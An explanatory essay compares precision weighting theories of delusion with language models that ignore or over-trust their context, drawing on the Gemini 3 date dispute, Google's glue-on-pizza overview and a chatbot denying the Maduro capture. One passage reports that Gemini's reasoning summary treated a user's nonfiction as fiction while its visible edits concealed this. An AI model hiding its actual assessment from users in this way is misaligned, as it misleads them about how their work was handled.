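# Precision weighting theories of delusion and language models that ignore or over-trust their context

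## Why compare language models with delusions?

Precision weighting theories of delusion belong to computational psychiatry, which describes mental illness in terms of how the brain processes information. They propose that a person combines new evidence with a *prior*, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers before the evidence arrived. The person weights each by its *precision*, or how reliable they take it to be. The theories attribute delusions to errors in these weights.

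Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, face a problem that looks similar. They learn a great deal from the text they train on, and later a document, a search result or a user contradicts some of it. Sometimes a model sticks with what it learned when it should accept the new information, and sometimes it accepts the new information when it shouldn't.

### Three wrong answers

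In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's new model, Gemini 3, a day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which he wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". He gave it articles and images from that year, and Gemini called all of them fake. It listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model ran a search and reversed itself. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reproduces its reply, "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong".

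The same company had been embarrassed by the opposite error eighteen months earlier. In May 2024, Google had just opened AI Overviews, search summaries written by a language model, to everyone in the United States. One of them recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit post that was apparently a joke. Google's public explanation, *AI Overviews*, blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" from discussion forums and described a similar case involving the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google this before, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously, but a geological software firm had republished a satirical piece on the subject, and the overview linked to it.

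A third incident resembles the Gemini one but is probably a different kind of failure. On 3 January 2026 the United States struck Venezuela and announced that it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, as Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Wired attributed this to that version's training data, which ended in September 2024.

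CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a piece by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gives a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT rejected evidence of the raid. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was more likely in the software that decides whether a question needs a search. If so, ChatGPT had no report of the raid to reject when it gave its earlier answer.

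The question itself gave the model a little evidence, because people seldom ask about the capture of a president unless they have heard something, but this was much weaker evidence than Karpathy's pile of articles. Perplexity, an AI search service, dismissed even that evidence. Its reply said that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question, and suggested misinformation as the probable source. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's system did not make the mistake.

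### What a language model has to weigh

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The model also learns facts this way, since a model that reliably continues "The capital of France is" must have stored the answer somehow. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. It stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has no training text.

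The *context* is the text a model is given when it answers. It includes the user's messages, any documents and tool results, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions the developer places before the conversation. In *retrieval*, software searches the web or a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context.

Retrieval is a common remedy for stale or patchy parametric knowledge, but it only works if the model uses what it finds. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned. A case in which the two support different answers is a *knowledge conflict*. (Training text can also contradict itself, which leaves the weights supporting more than one answer. Augenstein treats that separately, as "intra-memory"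 conflict.)

It is less clear how often this matters in practice than the famous cases suggest. Augenstein's group compared passages from real searches with the artificial ones common in earlier tests. Conflicts were rare in the real passages, and the artificial data exaggerated how often models depart from what the context supports. Karpathy's afternoon with Gemini is probably not typical of ordinary search queries.

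*Faithfulness* means agreement between an answer and the context, whether or not the context is true. The glue advice was faithful but false. Gemini's repeated claim about the year was false and unfaithful to the articles, but once it had the search results, its answer was faithful and true. A summary that ignored the joke and recommended, say, less sauce would have been unfaithful to the forum post but correct. So neither "follow the context" nor "trust your training" works as a general rule. A model needs some estimate of *source reliability*, the probability that what a source says is correct.

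The Gemini case may not have been a knowledge conflict. Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version of the model "with a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, two parts of the context contradicted each other, and Gemini followed the developer's text over the user's. We could then learn little from the case about its parametric knowledge.

Other reports make it less likely that this is the whole story. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on AI, used Gemini 3 with a system prompt that gave the correct date. Google's displayed summary of the model's reasoning showed that it still treated her nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario", but the edits it returned gave no hint of this. Another user found that it treated web search results as suspect. Seven months earlier, a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, described the previous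 generation dismissing correct dates as a clock error on the user's machine. When the user challenged it, the model apologised, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now". These are anecdotes from people who had noticed something odd, but they all describe a model discounting information in its context.

Some doubt on Gemini's part was reasonable, because users can paste in forged articles and a model without search has no way to check them. Its initial assumption about the date is harder to defend. People use a model only after its training has ended, often long after, so it should expect a date beyond its cutoff. Karpathy's account doesn't show whether the fault was a bad prior, too much weight on a prior that was merely out of date, or too little trust in anything the user supplied.

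The search tool's effect hints at the last of them, since news that had not swayed the model when a user pasted it in did sway it when the tool delivered it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in all nine models it measured, the prior had less weight against a tool's output than against a user's sentence.

The pizza case is also incomplete, because Google's explanation does not include what the same model would have answered without the forum post. The model's parametric knowledge almost certainly did not favour glue, but that is a guess. Google had designed the system to show only information that top web results support, so its reliance on the post was partly a product decision. Most of the fixes Google listed, such as limiting satire and user-written content, change which text the system uses or whether a summary appears at all. None of this shows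 that the model became better at recognising jokes.

### Delusions and hallucinations

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Under its glossary definition, the belief must also be false, rest on incorrect inference about external reality, and not be one that the person's culture ordinarily accepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man with Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. In Cotard delusion, a person believes that they have died or ceased to exist.

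Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of the glossary definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out that a delusion can be true. Someone may have the delusion that their spouse is unfaithful when the spouse is in fact unfaithful. The belief is still a delusion because it resists counterevidence. But some authors argue that people with delusions can respond to evidence about them, and others hold that delusions are imaginings which the person mistakes for beliefs.

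Resistance to evidence is the part of the definition of delusion that is useful for a comparison with language models. Falsity is better left out, because a reasoner can handle its evidence badly and still reach a true conclusion. Faithfulness and truth are separate in much the same way, since a model's answer can be faithful to its context and still be false.

A hallucination is an experience, whereas a delusion, on the usual view, is a belief. In the Open Encyclopedia's example, a person hallucinates when she sees and hears a second head on her own body, and is deluded when she believes that she has two heads. Either can occur without the other. In Capgras delusion, the man lacks the feeling he would normally have when he looks at his wife, but he need not see anything that isn't there.

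The "hallucinations" of language models are different again. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* traces the word to software that produced sharp images of faces from blurred ones and was meant to add detail that the input lacked. The word came to mean a defect only with language models, where it refers to output that is implausible or departs from its source. There is still no agreed definition. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* separates factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the source or the instructions. By that division, the glue advice was at most a factual hallucination. Google preferred not to use the word for such errors at all, saying that the system had not made anything up.

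"Delusion" has already been used as a term in machine learning. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, apply it to any wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than its average for right answers. When prompted to reconsider, the models stuck to these answers more often than to their less confident mistakes. This resembles clinical delusion, although the prompts contained no new evidence. Unlike clinical delusions, which resist evidence, most of these errors disappeared when the researchers supplied 20 retrieved passages per question. Confident errors fell by 65 to 72 percent in the three models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, they fell from 7.3 to 2.6 percent of all answers.

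### The question

Theories of delusion have to explain how a delusion starts as well as why it resists evidence. In one family of theories, described in the Open Encyclopedia, a delusion starts with faulty signals of *prediction error*, the difference between what a person expected and what they observed. The signals draw attention to events that don't deserve it, and the person arrives at a strange belief that explains them. The belief then persists despite strong evidence against it. Someone with a delusion thus seems to have taken some evidence far too seriously and other evidence not seriously enough. Google's systems made both errors, the first with the pizza and the second with Gemini. Can one account of how a reasoner balances its prior against its evidence explain both?

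The comparison concerns how a system combines two sources of information that disagree. It does not diagnose models. Clinicians also consider a person's distress, their daily functioning and what the people around them believe, and most of that has no counterpart in a chat transcript. Gemini's contrite apology is not a sign of a disordered inner life either, since a program that learned from human writing will produce the words people use when they turn out to be wrong. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that language models contain computational structures of psychopathology, which grow denser as models get larger. The question of how models weigh priors against evidence does not depend on whether that claim is right.

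Nobody appears to have tested the whole comparison. Psychiatrists have run experiments on patients, and computer scientists have measured knowledge conflicts in language models, but many of the links between the two literatures are untested inferences.

A precision weighting account can fit any error if the theorist chooses the weight after seeing the error. For example, anyone could say that Gemini gave its prior too much weight and that AI Overviews gave theirs too little. To be useful, the account should let someone measure the weight in one setting and use it to predict the model's answers in another.

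Precision weighting cannot explain the model's answer in the Maduro case, where the model never received the evidence, unless its decision to search depends on how confident it already is. An overweighted prior could then stop it from searching. AI companies do not disclose how their models decide when to search, so outsiders cannot currently tell whether this happens.

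## What is precision weighting?

Suppose someone believes a room is about 20 degrees, and a thermometer reads 30. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, determines what they should believe next. They multiply the prior probability of each possible temperature by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of this reading if that temperature were the true one. Then they rescale the results to add up to one. Researchers compare people and language models with an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical reasoner that follows the rule exactly.

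### Averaging a belief with an observation

The calculation is short if the prior and the thermometer's errors both follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Variance measures how wide the curve is, and precision is one divided by the variance, so a narrow curve has high precision. Let the prior have mean m and precision P, and let the observation u have precision U. The prior probability of a temperature x is proportional to exp(−P(x − m)²/2), and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−U(u − x)²/2). Multiplying the two adds their exponents, which gives another bell curve. Its peak is where the slope of the combined exponent is zero, which requires P(x − m) = U(u − x). Solving for x gives

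new estimate = (P × m + U × u) / (P + U)

This is the average of the prior and the observation, with each counting in proportion to its precision. The same formula, rearranged, is

new estimate = m + [U / (P + U)] × (u − m)

The term u − m is the prediction error, here 10 degrees. The fraction in front of it is the *learning rate*, the share of that error added to the estimate. Theories of psychosis mostly use this second form. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the new belief as the old one plus a precision-weighted prediction error.

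If a prior estimate of 20 degrees has a precision of 4 and a thermometer reading of 30 degrees has a precision of 1, the learning rate is one fifth and the new estimate is 22 degrees. If the precisions are swapped, the learning rate is four fifths and the new estimate is 28 degrees. Only the ratio of the precisions matters here, so precisions of 400 and 100 would also give 22 degrees.

*Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* shows that, in this simplest case, the precision of the new belief is P + U. The sum is 5 whichever way round the precisions are, and it would still be 5 if the thermometer had read 300. A reasoner with fixed precisions never concludes that the thermometer is broken, so they move a fifth of the way towards an absurd reading and end up more certain than before.

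### Choosing between answers

Many disagreements have no halfway point. If a model's training supports one president and a news article supports another, there is nothing to average except the probabilities. The *log-odds* of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its alternative. They are zero when the two are equally likely and positive when the answer is the likelier one. Logarithms also turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

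final log-odds = prior weight × prior log-odds + evidence weight × evidence log-odds

The *prior weight* is the factor by which a reasoner multiplies its earlier log-odds when evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, this weight and the weight on the evidence are both one. A reasoner whose prior weight is above one counts some of the prior twice, and a reasoner whose prior weight is below one ignores some of it.

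If a reasoner is 80 percent sure of its answer, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time names the only alternative, the reasoner's confidence should fall to about 31 percent. In 100 cases where the reasoner is 80 percent sure, its answer is right in 80, and the source wrongly names the alternative in 8 of those. The alternative is right in the other 20, and the source names it in 18. The source therefore names the alternative in 26 cases, and the reasoner is right in 8 of those 26.

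In natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are 1.39 and the evidence log-odds are −2.20, negative because the evidence opposes the answer. They add up to −0.81, which is again 31 percent. With a prior weight of 0.4 and a normal evidence weight, confidence in the original answer falls to 16 percent. The reasoner correctly changes its answer but is too sure of the new one. With an evidence weight of 0.4 and a normal prior weight, confidence falls only to 62 percent, and the reasoner keeps an answer it should have dropped.

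The example has only two possible answers, and adding more would change the evidence log-odds. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* derives the correction. Suppose there are ten possible answers, and a source that is right 90% of the time spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. It then gives each wrong answer once in 90 times, so when it names an answer, the evidence favours that answer over any single rival by 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the two-answer case. If the source always makes the same mistake, the ratio for that answer is 9 to 1 again. How much to trust a source therefore depends on which answer it gives as well as how often it is right.

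### Four things called precision

*The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" both for confidence in a chosen plan and for a multiplier on incoming signals. It does so openly, but sharing one word makes it easy to switch between meanings without noticing. At least four meanings of "precision" need separate names.

Confidence in an answer is the probability a reasoner gives it, such as the 80 percent above. Psychologists also study metacognitive confidence, a person's judgement about their own decision. Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, distinguish metacognitive confidence from precision, which they define as the estimated reliability of prediction errors.

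*Firmness* is the number of new observations a current belief is worth when the reasoner revises it. Coin tosses show how it differs from confidence. An ideal observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. One head in two tosses gives 50 percent, and so do 20 heads in 40. After one more head, the observer who saw two tosses moves to 60 percent and the observer who saw 40 moves to 51 percent. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to separate what a belief predicts from how much evidence it is worth, which it measures by adding new tosses. If the old evidence affects the revised prediction twice as much as 16 new tosses do, the old belief is worth 32 tosses.

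In the temperature example, firmness is the ratio of the prior's precision to the thermometer's. A prior with a precision of 4 counts as much as four readings from a thermometer with a precision of 1. Firmness matters when someone estimates an unknown quantity, such as a coin's bias, from repeated observations. It doesn't apply to the example with the 90 percent source, where the log-odds alone determine how far the ideal observer moves.

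Estimated source reliability is how often the reasoner thinks a source is right, which may differ from how often it is right. The experiments in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* separated the two by changing participants' expectations. People who expected stronger signals reported more confidence and, in one experiment, more vivid perceptions, although the signals were no stronger and they performed no better.

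Limanowski and colleagues imagine a quarterback who can't see a teammate clearly but can hear them shouting, and so attends more to hearing. This requires separate reliability estimates for sight and sound. A general gain multiplies all evidence, so it would turn both up or down together.

A researcher can't tell from a single answer whether a reasoner has a low evidence weight or distrusts the source. The *evidence shift* is the amount that the evidence adds to the log-odds of the answer it supports. An evidence weight of 0.4 shrinks this shift from 2.20 to 0.88. A reasoner with a normal evidence weight gets the same shift if it thinks the source is right only 71 percent of the time. To distinguish the two, the researcher could ask the reasoner how reliable it thinks the source is, or check whether it also discounts other sources.

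The gain may also vary with the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models people who perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely. They give weak signals too much weight (above one) and strong signals too little (below one). A researcher who tested them only with strong signals would wrongly conclude that they underweight evidence in general.

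### Estimating precision in a changing world

A thermometer reading doesn't show how precise it is. Limanowski and colleagues stress that the brain has to infer how reliable its signals are, which is one reason the theory is hierarchical. A lower level estimates the temperature, and a higher level estimates how much to trust the lower level's prediction errors or how quickly the temperature changes. In the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, a widely used model of this kind, errors larger than the model predicted raise the higher level's estimate of *volatility*, the speed at which the true value changes. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* gives the example of the exchange rate between the dollar and the Swiss franc in early 2010. The model's volatility estimate rose sharply when investors realised that Greece was insolvent.

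Volatility should raise the learning rate, because old information goes out of date. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, start from a standard formula, the Kalman filter:

learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the variance of the current belief, v is the volatility and s is the variance of the noise in each observation. If w is 1, s is 4 and nothing changes, the learning rate is one fifth, and the estimate moves from 20 to 22 as before. Each further observation reduces w, so the learning rate falls to a sixth, then a seventh, and so on towards zero. If v is 15 at the outset, the learning rate is four fifths and the estimate moves to 28. As long as v stays at a fixed value above zero, the learning rate levels off above zero.

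The same reasoning applies to a language model after its knowledge cutoff, although this is an inference from the formula that Piray and Daw did not test. Each month without new observations adds volatility to the variance of a belief. A model should therefore become less sure of who holds an office or what the latest software version is, but it can stay just as sure of the boiling point of water. A single prior weight for all facts, even if right on average, would be too high for facts that change often and too low for facts that are stable.

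Noise should have the opposite effect to volatility and lower the learning rate, but both produce surprising observations. A reading of 30 in a room that was at 20 may mean that someone turned on the heating, or that the thermometer is noisy. The next few readings can distinguish the two, because they will stay near 30 if the room has warmed up and scatter around 20 if the thermometer is noisy. Piray and Daw point out that a learner who can detect only noise or only volatility will attribute all of the surprise to the one it can detect.

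In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) looked for such learners among 2,532 people who played an online game. Players moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements were the source of volatility, and the wind was the source of noise. On average, people raised their learning rate when the bird moved more and lowered it when the wind was stronger. But 349 players clearly raised it in strong wind, apparently mistaking the wind for movement by the bird, and 315 apparently mistook the bird's movement for wind. Another 526 clearly adjusted in the right direction for both the bird and the wind. More than half of the sample fitted none of these profiles, so the groups are extremes and don't divide everyone into types.

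The 349 players followed noisy evidence too closely because they misjudged how fast the world changes. Their learning rates may have been right for the rate of change they assumed.

### A weak prior or overrated evidence?

Over-trust of evidence can come from too little precision on the prior or too much on the evidence. Sterzer and colleagues attribute psychosis to "decreased precision of prior beliefs and/or increased precision of sensory data". A single estimate can't distinguish these causes. In the temperature example, an estimate of 28 shows only that the observation had four times the precision of the prior.

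The reasoner who ended at 16 percent could also have got there in two ways. A prior weight of 0.4 produces that figure, but so does a normal prior weight combined with a belief that the 90 percent source is right just over 95 percent of the time. The table shows both reasoners' final confidence in their original answer in other situations. The last two rows assume that the prior weight applies again each time a source speaks.

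| Situation | Ideal observer | Prior weight of 0.4 | Source overrated at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, source disagrees | 31% | 16% | 16% |
| 99% sure, source disagrees | 92% | 41% | 83% |
| 80% sure, source agrees | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| 80% sure, one source disagrees, then another agrees | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% sure, one source agrees, then another disagrees | 80% | 25% | 80% |

With only one source, a reasoner who only overrates the source and a reasoner who gives their prior too little weight differ most when the prior is strong. If the source contradicts an answer they were 99 percent sure of, the first reasoner keeps the answer and the second abandons it. If the source agrees with the prior, the first becomes more confident than they should be and the second ends up less confident than they should be. When two equally good sources contradict each other, their order matters only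 to the second reasoner, who favors the later one.

A researcher can therefore measure the prior weight by keeping the source fixed and varying how sure the reasoner is beforehand. On a plot of final log-odds against prior log-odds, the slope of the line is the prior weight and its intercept gives the evidence shift.

This only works if the researcher knows the prior. Given the same evidence, someone who starts 80 percent sure and has a prior weight of 0.4 reaches almost the same belief as someone who starts 64 percent sure and follows Bayes' rule. Experimenters often assume that participants' priors match the statistics of the task. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) object in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* that people differ in their priors and in how undesirable they find different actions. A player who keeps throwing short of a target may expect it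 to be closer than it is, or may be saving effort.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of prior, likelihood and cost can produce the same behaviour. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when this happens in tasks where people estimate a quantity, such as the angle of a line. If every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise, the prior and the costs of error are generally impossible to separate. In one simulation with 10,000 trials, models that assumed the wrong costs fitted the data as well as the correct model but produced the wrong prior. Experimenters can usually remove the ambiguity by varying the noise, for example by showing the line for less time on some trials. But the proof assumes an observer who follows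 Bayes' rule, so a person who gives their prior less weight than the rule requires would be mistaken for one with a vaguer prior.

The effect of evidence on an existing belief is easier to study in language models than in people, because a person who has already answered a question remembers doing so and may defend the answer for that reason alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measured the probability a model gave each answer before it saw any evidence, then posed the same question with the evidence included in a separate run, where the model had no memory of its first answer.

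## How is precision weighting meant to explain delusions?

Delusions and hallucinations are the main symptoms of *psychosis*, a loss of contact with the reality that other people share. In 1974 the psychologist Brendan Maher proposed that a delusion is a hypothesis someone forms to explain a strange experience that seems important. In his view, the experience is abnormal, but the person reasons about it much as anyone else would.

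According to precision weighting theories, delusions explain something, but the reasoning behind them is not normal. In *Delusional Predictions and Explanations*, Parrott quotes Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith's 2009 argument that a strange perception is not enough to cause a delusion. If it were, inducing such a perception in a healthy person should produce a false belief, but in several experiments it did not.

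### From a small error to a new belief

Most of these theories build on *predictive coding*, a general theory of the brain. It describes the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only what it failed to predict. Low levels handle things like edges and sounds, while high levels handle people and their intentions.

In the account that Sterzer and colleagues call canonical, the brain's priors are too imprecise, or it treats sensory evidence as too precise. Suppose a stranger coughs as someone walks past. Nobody predicts the exact moment of a cough, so there is always some prediction error, but normally it has little effect. When the precisions are out of balance, the same error has a large effect and the cough feels significant, as do a parked car and a phrase on the radio. In this state, which psychiatrists call delusional mood, the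 world seems to have changed in some way that the person can't identify, and coincidences seem meaningful.

Small revisions don't stop the errors. Fletcher and Frith proposed that the errors then travel further up the hierarchy, to increasingly abstract beliefs. Eventually the person arrives at a belief that would make the events unsurprising, for example that strangers are coughing to signal to one another.

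The account also has a proposed biological basis. Sterzer and colleagues link imprecise priors to underactive NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, and over-precise evidence to excess dopamine. The dopamine link incorporates an older theory, *aberrant salience*, in which too much dopamine makes trivial events seem important.

Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, illustrate the account with a car whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. The driver takes the car to a garage, which finds nothing wrong, but the light keeps flashing. The driver begins to suspect the garage, and then the guide that recommended it. Each suspicion is reasonable for someone who trusts the light, though it seems slightly paranoid to anyone who hasn't seen it. The driver's mistake is to overestimate how reliable the light is.

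Adams and colleagues wanted to show that one fault could produce several symptoms, so they simulated an eye following a moving target. When they lowered the precision of the high-level predictions, the eye tracked the target less well while it was hidden behind a screen, but slightly better than the normal eye when the target reversed without warning. People with schizophrenia show both effects. This supports the theory better than a simulation in which tracking only got worse, because we would not expect a general impairment, such as tiredness or poor attention, to improve performance on anything. But the simulation shows only that the mechanism could produce these eye movements, which are very different from beliefs.

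### Hallucinations and strong priors

Hallucinations suggest the opposite fault, since a person who hears a voice in a silent room seems to be relying too much on expectation and too little on their ears. In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent that alternates between talking and listening and has to infer whether anyone else is speaking. It hallucinated when it expected a voice and estimated the precision of its hearing as low, so that silence counted for very little as evidence against a voice.

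Experimenters can induce hallucinations by repeatedly pairing two stimuli and then presenting only the first, which some people experience as both. According to *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, the effect is stronger in people with a history of hallucinations, and in models fitted to their responses, it results from heavier weighting of priors.

Weak priors can also explain hearing voices, though less directly. The brain normally predicts the effects of a person's own actions, including silent inner speech, and turns down the resulting signals. If that prediction fails, inner speech is surprising and seems to come from someone else. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that both accounts may be partly right. A strong prior for speech could turn noise in the auditory system into words, and a failed prediction could make those words seem to come from someone else.

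Even for hallucinations, "strong priors" may be too simple an explanation. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* treats a strong prior as a low learning rate, and simulated observers who were merely slow to learn failed the study's criteria for a plausible mechanism. Observers who only started out expecting a sound also failed, because they would have corrected that expectation during the task, which does not match patients' responses.

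### Weak priors below, strong priors above

One compromise puts the two faults at different levels of the hierarchy. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that weak low-level priors leave perception uncertain and that the brain compensates by relying more on abstract beliefs. The stage of illness may also matter, since delusions are often still changeable in early psychosis and become fixed later. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* reports a pattern of this kind, with weaker perceptual priors in people at risk of psychosis and stronger cognitive priors in patients having a first episode.

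A second simulation by Adams and colleagues shows how compensation might create a false belief. In their theory, a movement starts with a prediction that the arm is moving, which is false until the muscles make it true. The brain therefore has to briefly lower the precision of sensations from the arm, or the evidence that the arm is still would cancel the prediction. When the researchers reduced this damping, the simulated person stopped moving, which they compare to catatonia. Raising the precision of higher-level beliefs restored movement, but the sensations remained too precise, and the force they indicated always fell a little short of the prediction. The simulated person explained the shortfall by inferring that an outside force was pushing back.

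The simulated person formed a false belief because a strong prior compensated for a fault at a lower level. This is the clearest demonstration of the compromise, but the false belief arose only during a movement, whereas people can believe in a conspiracy for years.

The compromise also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can fit either result to it by assigning weak priors to a low level and strong priors to a high one. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which level a task measures. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, ask why the weighting should fail in opposite directions at different levels, and why this doesn't produce a much wider range of distorted beliefs.

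### Counting the same evidence twice

Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed a different fault, *circular inference*, in which the brain counts the same information twice. A person makes a similar mistake when they start a rumour, hear it back from a friend and take this as confirmation. *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) describes how this double counting could happen between levels of the brain.

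Signals pass up and down the hierarchy, mostly through connections that excite the cells they reach. Sensory evidence strengthens a high-level belief, which sends a prediction back down. Inhibition normally cancels the part of the prediction that only repeats what the lower level sent up. If inhibition is too weak, the brain treats the repeated part as independent prior knowledge and adds it to the evidence it came from. Jardri and colleagues call this an ascending loop, which they say makes us "expect what we see". In a descending loop, a prior alters activity in sensory areas and returns as apparent evidence, so that we "see what we expect".

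The effect can be large. In the earlier example, an ideal observer who was 80 percent sure dropped to 31 percent when a source that is right 90 percent of the time disagreed. An observer who counts the source's statement twice drops to about 5 percent, as if the source were right almost 99 percent of the time.

An evidence weight of two would give the same result, so the arithmetic alone doesn't distinguish circular inference from a badly set weight. Jardri and colleagues separate them in two ways. In their version of the weighting model, a reasoner can at most trust a source completely, so adding one unit to the evidence log-odds adds at most one unit to the final log-odds, whereas loops can add more. Loops also mix the prior with the evidence, so the effect of the evidence depends on the strength of the prior, which it doesn't in the weighting model. Both tests require a choice between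 two answers. When people estimate a quantity and the distributions are bell curves, circular inference can also produce a weighted average, so researchers could easily mistake the loops for precision.

In the team's experiment, patients with more severe delusions had stronger ascending loops. But a model with some circularity also fitted healthy volunteers' responses better than one without, so some double counting may be normal.

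### Why does a delusion stay fixed?

In the canonical account, people with delusions have weak priors and so revise their beliefs too readily. If so, evidence against a delusion should overturn it as easily as earlier evidence overturned their ordinary beliefs. Sterzer and colleagues call the persistence of delusions an important unresolved question. The older dopamine theory doesn't explain it either. *Models of persecutory delusions* notes that aberrant salience does not explain how a belief becomes impossible to correct.

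One reply, from the hierarchical compromise, is that once a person adopts the delusion, it becomes a strong high-level prior and changes how they perceive later events. A related reply is that if errors continue whatever the person comes to believe, the brain may start treating them as noise and lower its learning rate. Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024), in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, object that neither reply explains how a person who was searching for explanations suddenly has an unshakeable one. Some patients describe the delusion as a revelation, an experience that a process of small corrections should not produce.

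Another proposal is that repeated recall strengthens delusions. Recalling a memory makes it briefly changeable before the brain stores it again. False prediction errors might keep reminding a person of the delusion without contradicting it, strengthening it each time. Lincoln and colleagues point out that nobody has established when a reminder strengthens a memory and when it helps weaken it.

Sterzer and colleagues also suggest that faulty precision could make other people seem unreliable. This would explain why delusions sometimes grow stronger when others try to refute them, without requiring an unusually strong prior. If someone is 80 percent sure that neighbours are spying on them, and thinks their doctor tells the truth about such things only 30 percent of the time, the doctor's denial should raise their confidence to 90 percent. An ideal observer with the same opinion of the doctor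 would also become more confident. This leaves unexplained how the person came to distrust the doctor.

Harding and colleagues offer the most detailed reply. They build on *hybrid predictive coding*, a model in which the brain makes a fast guess and then refines it slowly. The fast part has learned which conclusion usually follows from a given input and produces it directly. The slow part adjusts the guess to reduce prediction error, and its final answer trains the fast part. They illustrate the fast part with the puzzle "If 2x = 20, what is x?" Nearly everyone answers 10. Zero also works if x stands for a missing digit, but people find that answer hard to see once they have read the line as algebra.

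This system might produce a delusion in two ways. First, the brain may apply a guess learned in one setting to another. In a horror film, a bread knife in a drawer means something terrible will happen. If someone makes the same guess in a friend's kitchen, their knowledge that kitchen knives are harmless should correct it, but may not if their priors are weak.

In the second way, the slow part does search for a better guess, but the search can stop before it finds the best one. Harding and colleagues compare this to walking downhill in the dark. The walker stops where the ground is level, which may be a pit in the hillside rather than the bottom of the valley. For example, a speaker makes a mistake and sees a colleague smile. The smile could be friendly or gloating, and the search stops at "gloating" because it fits well enough. That answer then trains the fast part, so the next search starts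 closer to "gloating". After days or weeks, the person perceives malice immediately, even though the slow part works normally.

This model explains both the sudden conviction and its persistence, which the earlier replies did not. It works best for ambiguous evidence, such as smiles, and less well for beliefs that plain facts contradict. Harding and colleagues describe the proposal as "preliminary and conceptual". They had not modelled delusions formally, and they added to hybrid predictive coding the idea that the brain selects from a library of learned guesses. They predict that learning should increase upward signals in the hierarchy, relative to downward ones, more in people with delusions than in others.

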